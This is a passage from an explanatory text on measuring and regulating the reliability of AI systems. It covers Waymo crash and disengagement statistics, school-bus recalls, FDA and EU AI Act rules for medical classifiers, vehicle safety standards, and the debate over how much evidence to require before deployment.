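The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average driving, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would need the crash rate of taxi drivers. Waymo knows of no public data on that rate.

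Some Waymo cars travel with no one inside to injure, but this probably explains little of the reduction in injury crashes, because airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference in injury crashes.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would make that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so

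95% upper bound on r = 3/n

This is called the rule of three. It also gives the 0.3% bound on the error rate of a classifier that makes no errors on 1,000 randomly changed copies of an image.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

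Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. A fleet driving four million miles a week, slightly more than Waymo averaged in the first half of 2026, would need over 40 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle whether its fleet is safe. Some of its three most serious crashes may have been fatal, and the national rate also covers freeways and country roads. Waymo's rate and the national rate also count crashes differently. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, that counts as one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a human-driven one, that counts as one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car's rate is twice as high, even though each human-driven car in the first example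 also crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's benchmark avoids this problem by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software versions, and a good record for the old versions does not guarantee that the next will be as safe. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that it evaluates each new version before release.

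### Counting takeovers instead of crashes

Researchers can get results sooner by counting a more common event. California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a person in the driver's seat to report every disengagement, which occurs when the software fails or the person needs to take control to drive safely. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. It uses disengagements partly because responsibility for a collision is often hard to determine.

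Their model multiplies each car's mileage by a baseline rate that can change over time. A falling baseline is called reliability growth. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a simpler version to the monthly totals:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

If β is −0.072, as for Cruise, the rate falls by about 7% a month, since e^(−0.072) is 0.93.

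| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (not significant) |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (not significant) |

The usual Poisson model assumes that the variance of a monthly count equals its mean, but Waymo's counts varied about twice as much, possibly because its routes or fleet changed. After Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this, the 95% interval for the monthly change ran from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. They recommend continuing to monitor the counts instead of claiming progress.

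Even a clear fall in disengagements would be weak evidence that a car had become safer. A company that tells its operators to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars are safer. The rate also depends on the type of road. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, which may explain part of its high rate.

The disengagement count also leaves out hazards that nobody reacts to, as Pan and colleagues point out. In Tempe, the distracted operator did not react until it was too late. An inattentive operator can therefore make a car's disengagement record look better.

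Waymo had 83 disengagements per million miles in these tests, more than 100 times the rate of injury crashes in its driverless fleet. Some of the disengagements may have prevented crashes, but they count the same as those that happened for trivial reasons. Disengagement rates are more useful for tracking one company's progress on similar routes than for ranking companies by safety.

### Simulating rare events

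The most dangerous situations are so rare that almost every recorded mile is useless for studying them, a problem researchers call the curse of rarity. It is an extreme form of class imbalance, so it affects training as well as testing.

Scenario testing tries to avoid this problem by skipping the uneventful miles. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car fails to stop in 1% of these encounters. The car would then have one such collision per 100 million miles on average. Engineers can simulate 10,000 of these encounters and expect about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%. They then multiply the failure rate by the frequency of the encounter on real roads to estimate collisions per mile. Observing 100 such collisions on the road would take about ten billion miles of driving.

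The result is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the encounter happens. The simulated sensors also have to fail as real ones do, which is difficult to simulate for fog and glare. One faulty part can also cause errors in another. Pan and colleagues describe a study that injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and localisation (its estimate of its own position). Statistical models in which the two parts' errors were independent fitted the results worse than one in which errors could spread from one part to the other, so engineers can't safely calculate the car's failure rate by multiplying those of its parts.

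Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many human mistakes. But human crashes cannot include situations that only software gets wrong, and engineers may not think to simulate those.

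### School buses in Austin

In Austin, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 84% below the benchmark, and it had no crashes with serious injuries. Yet the city's school district has recorded 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one case in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. Crash statistics leave out violations that do not lead to a collision, however dangerous they are.

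The problem began with a software update that most of the cars received in mid-September 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. In these cases the car had responded to the bus correctly at first, so a more accurate bus classifier would probably not have helped.

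In November 2025, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had flagged the case as uncertain, as the sepsis network COMPOSER does when it abstains, but the human assistant made the error.

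NHTSA opened a new investigation in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

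The useful measure here is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, not violations per mile. Nobody can calculate that share, or compare it with the share for human drivers, without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Human drivers also break this law often, and five passed the same bus on 12 January. By the rule of three, 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. Waymo could collect that evidence much faster than evidence about deaths, partly by staging encounters on a closed track.

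In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a Santa Monica school during drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The large reduction in pedestrian injuries is an average, so it does not show whether this car should have been driving more slowly.

### Other recalls

Waymo's other recalls also concern particular situations, and the corrections varied:

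- **Utility poles (2024).** After a car hit a pole in Phoenix, Waymo changed the software's response to poles. It also corrected its maps, because a missing road edge next to a pole had contributed to the risk, according to NHTSA.
- **Chains and gates (2025).** Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times in about two years, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) blames both the way the software detected the barriers and its response to them. A new software version made such collisions much less likely.
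- **Flooded roads (2026).** A car on a 40 mph road detected deep water but only slowed down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that kept the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding, while Waymo developed a permanent one.
- **Freeway construction zones (2026).** In 13 incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs or between cones into closed areas. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one, according to NHTSA.

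Seven of the construction-zone incidents happened on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place, so their errors are not fully independent and the intervals for Waymo's crash rates are probably too narrow. But shared software also allows a correction to reach every car quickly. The correction for school buses took 12 days to install across the fleet.

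A bad update could still do a lot of harm before it showed up in the long-term average. Suppose an update tripled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, while the fleet drove eight million miles. The update would cause about 11 extra injury crashes, but Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

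## What regulators ask about performance that varies

Waymo didn't need federal approval to send its cars the faulty school-bus update in 2025, but it had to file a recall once the fault counted as a safety defect. A company generally needs authorization before it can sell a chest X-ray classifier in the United States. The table outlines the main rules.

| Product | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
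| US medical device | Authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions; recalls |
| US decision software exempt from device law | No FDA review | No device reports to the FDA |
| EU medical device | For most diagnostic software, a check by an independent testing body | Monitoring plan; reports of serious incidents and harmful trends |
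| US car | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards | Defect investigations and recalls |
| EU car | Approval by a national authority | Checks on production cars; recalls |

### How the FDA authorizes a classifier

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

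None of these routes sets a minimum AUC or a maximum performance gap between hospitals. A company with an X-ray classifier typically tests the finished model on old images with known diagnoses. FDA reviewers can ask for results by hospital, scanner and patient group, and draft guidance from January 2025 recommends such breakdowns. But comparison with an older device is a weak test of robustness, because the two can count as equivalent even if both do equally badly on a new scanner.

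A significant change to an authorized device normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let companies avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and what harm the changes could do. For example, a plan might let a company release an X-ray network retrained on images from a new scanner, provided that its sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of test images from every scanner already in use.

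Such plans suit classifiers because retraining can change a network's errors even when its average accuracy stays the same. But a plan that checks only the overall AUC would miss the kind of threshold problem that raised recall rates in the London mammography study.

### Where the sepsis alarms fall

Some hospital software is exempt from device law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

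- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes every network that reads scans. The last is the hardest for a sepsis alarm that uses patient records to meet, because a nurse may see which inputs raised the score but can't work through hundreds of trees while a patient is deteriorating. The FDA's 2022 guidance included software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis among its examples of devices. A January 2026 revision loosened parts of the guidance, mainly for software that gives a single recommendation.

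Practice has been less consistent than the guidance. Epic released both versions of its sepsis model as part of its records software, without FDA authorization. The University of California San Diego built COMPOSER for its own hospitals, and the FDA has mostly concentrated on commercial products. In 2024, however, the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. One hospital can therefore use FDA-reviewed software while another uses unreviewed software for much the same purpose.

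Starting in January 2025, a separate federal rule required makers of certified records software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including any external validation. The rule did not require a tool to pass a test, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement.

### How many authorized devices had clinical evidence

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 devices had results from a randomized trial. Some companies may have given the FDA data that they never published, so the share of devices without any clinical data is probably lower than 43%. But hospitals can't use unpublished data to judge whether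 a classifier is likely to work on their patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 authorized devices (6%) had been recalled, accounting for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Lee and colleagues link early recalls to gaps in clinical validation. This is plausible, but the two could also be correlated because some types of device have both less testing and more faults.

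The 6% is a poor estimate of how many classifiers perform badly. It could be too high because a recall can concern a fault outside the classifier, or too low because many of the devices were new and a recall requires someone to notice the problem. For example, a network that starts missing one more cancer in ten after a scanner upgrade may never be recalled.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These systems include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent check before sale. The company must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

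Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. The appropriate level of performance depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article does not specify which corruptions or shifts a test should include. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", without specifying how large a change a classifier must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A vague standard has one advantage, since a fixed AUC of 0.85 would be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. But until technical standards fill in the details, a company and an inspector can reasonably disagree about whether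 a model passes.

Article 15 requires companies whose systems keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data those systems later learn from. A sepsis alarm could easily have this problem, because its alerts can affect which patients are recorded as septic. A model retrained on those records will partly learn to repeat its own alerts.

The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change plans. If a company describes a learning system's future changes in its first assessment, those changes do not require a new one.

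### The European timetable in December 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products.

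A further exemption lets a company keep selling a model without meeting the new rules if it sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update an old classifier. For example, if a 2027 X-ray network does badly on a scanner introduced in 2029, retraining it could count as a significant change and require a full assessment, but the company could keep selling the old version without one.

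Article 15 may also cover less by the time it applies. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed simplifying medical device law and moving it to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where Article 15 does not apply directly. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December.

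TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the member states' version of the reform would leave safety gaps because it reduces independent checks. TÜV-Verband represents organisations that earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. Its concern is still relevant to classifiers, because a company that assesses its own model may have little incentive to test it at the hospitals where it performs worst.

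### Approval and recalls for cars

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own new cars meet federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A standard issued in 2024 includes track tests of automatic braking for pedestrians, some in the dark, but no federal standard tests everything a driverless car has to recognise. If the manufacturer or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must correct it at no charge and notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists.

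This system allows quick corrections, such as Waymo's school-bus update, but the evidence often comes from crashes. The National Academies point out that NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of a car's development, while the US aviation regulator takes part from early on.

In the European Union (EU), a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the approval is valid in every member state. The EU's vehicle safety law covers cars, trucks, buses and trailers. A manufacturer whose technology doesn't fit the existing rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the approval law if it shows that the technology is at least as safe. Tesla compiled its summary of evidence on FSD for this kind of exemption.

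The AI Act affects cars only indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. That duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but car makers have no direct obligation under Article 15. The evidence they must provide depends on how the Commission translates Article 15 into vehicle tests.

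Many vehicle tests come from United Nations regulations, which the European Union applies and the United States does not. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, at up to 130 km/h. A car must pass a standard set of scenarios, which the National Academies compare to a driving test. The UN forum responsible for these rules scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. It places more emphasis on a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the remaining risks are tolerable) and on monitoring after sale.

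### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers also follow voluntary standards. The oldest of the main three, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A classifier can also fail without any malfunction, when it encounters something unlike the limited data it learned from. ISO 21448 covers such failures. According to the National Academies, it addresses systems that work as intended but encounter situations beyond their capabilities, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways.

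The Tempe crash falls mainly under ISO 21448. The sensors worked, and the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions because Uber had designed it to. Engineers looking for broken parts would have found none. Reviewers applying ISO 21448 should have asked what the car would do when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk or when the software kept changing an object's label.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers choosing training data, testing the model and monitoring it in use. In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) compare all three standards with how developers build neural network classifiers. They consider it impractical to calculate a deep network's safety risk from its structure, and recommend estimating it from counts of true and false positives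 and negatives. Those counts are useful but describe only the situations in the test set, while ISO 21448 is largely about situations that developers did not think to include.

### One model, two hospitals

Suppose a company's diagnostic classifier has an AUC of 0.92 at one hospital and 0.82 at another. Suppose also that 5% of patients at each hospital have the disease, that each hospital sets its threshold to detect 80% of those cases, and that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. For every 1,000 patients, staff at each hospital would get 40 correct alerts, but staff at the first would also get about 120 false alerts, compared with about 310 at the second.

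The model could probably pass in the United States. If an older device has an AUC of 0.80 at both hospitals, the new one is at least as good at each. The company might also have tested it only at the first hospital, or reported one figure for both. A careful reviewer would ask for separate results for each hospital, but these can be inconclusive. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 with 50 sick and 450 healthy patients from each hospital, but it includes zero with 20 sick and 180 healthy patients from each.

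The model could also pass in Europe once Article 15 applies. The requirement to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" most naturally means consistency over time, so it may not cover a difference between two hospitals in the same month. Whether 0.82 is "appropriate" would depend on the disease and on rival products. The gap might come from a different mix of patients, as can happen with sepsis alarms. A better test is whether the model outperforms current practice at the second hospital.

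If the performance gap appears only after sale, nobody in the United States would normally have to report it. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. A low AUC does not fall into any of these categories, and it can be very hard to show that a missed alert caused a particular death. These duties do not apply to software outside device law.

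European rules would make disclosure more likely. Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and report a significant rise in harmful incidents, even if no single incident is serious. From August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act would also require the instructions to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy. A company that knew about the second hospital's result would find it hard to leave out. But a company that had never measured performance there would have nothing to disclose, unless its monitoring plan required the measurement.

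### Stricter evidence or earlier use

In their 2025 report, the National Academies favour more evidence before use. They want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, instead of investigators finding out after accidents. The report presents its conclusions as findings, not numbered recommendations, but it contains several specific proposals:

- Safety-critical systems should go through formal tests. For self-driving cars, these could include a live driving test in varied light and weather, supported by realistic simulation.
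- Experts should regularly update and randomise the test scenarios, so that companies can't design systems merely to pass them.
- Companies should report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would analyse the causes and publish the results.
- Companies should monitor systems continuously after release, and auditors should re-evaluate them periodically.

The main argument for stricter evidence is that classifiers make errors far more often than other safety equipment. The National Academies compare the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because a wrong label is not the same as a crash. Still, reaching that rate would take six independent checks, each wrong 3% of the time, and real sensors and models often fail together. The National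 Academies also conclude that general performance measures are usually not enough to evaluate safety, and call for measures tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios. Requiring separate results for each hospital or type of weather would follow that advice.

Epic's first sepsis model shows the harm that weak requirements can cause. Hospitals used it for about three years before the Michigan study showed how many cases it missed. A test at a few outside hospitals before release would probably have revealed the problem.

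Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Waymo's published figures imply one fewer crash with a serious injury or death for about every five million miles, compared with human drivers. If that is right, keeping a fleet that drives four million miles a week off the road for a year would lead to about 42 more such crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled the choice between introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most of the scenarios.

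Deaths are so rare per mile that a regulator would have to allow widespread use of a car to get proof that it is 10% safer. Uber could have argued in 2018 that deploying its car would save lives, but the car was not ready. That argument is much stronger from a company with a long record of fewer injuries than from a newcomer with a promising simulation.

Objections to stricter rules in health care are partly about duplication. Speakers at a conference covered in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* wanted a simpler European framework for AI in health products. Requiring two sets of paperwork for the same test delays a product without making it safer. Requiring a test at a second hospital isn't duplication, because it produces information that the first test could not.

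Regulators can reduce the conflict by allowing use in stages. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that safety engineers "restrict the domain" to achieve a certain level of safety. A regulator could authorize a classifier only for the scanners and patient groups on which the company has tested it, and extend the authorization as results come in. A hospital could also run a silent trial before switching on the alerts.

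How long such a trial takes depends on how quickly the true diagnosis becomes known. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, 5% of them with sepsis, would have 50 cases after one month, so a silent trial would delay a useful alarm only briefly. Outcomes in mammography take far longer to learn, and the Swedish trial needed more than four years to report its rate of interval cancers. If every country had to repeat that trial before using the software, women could wait years for a benefit that may already exist. It therefore makes more sense to require a short local check of the threshold and then follow the missed cancers after the software is in use.
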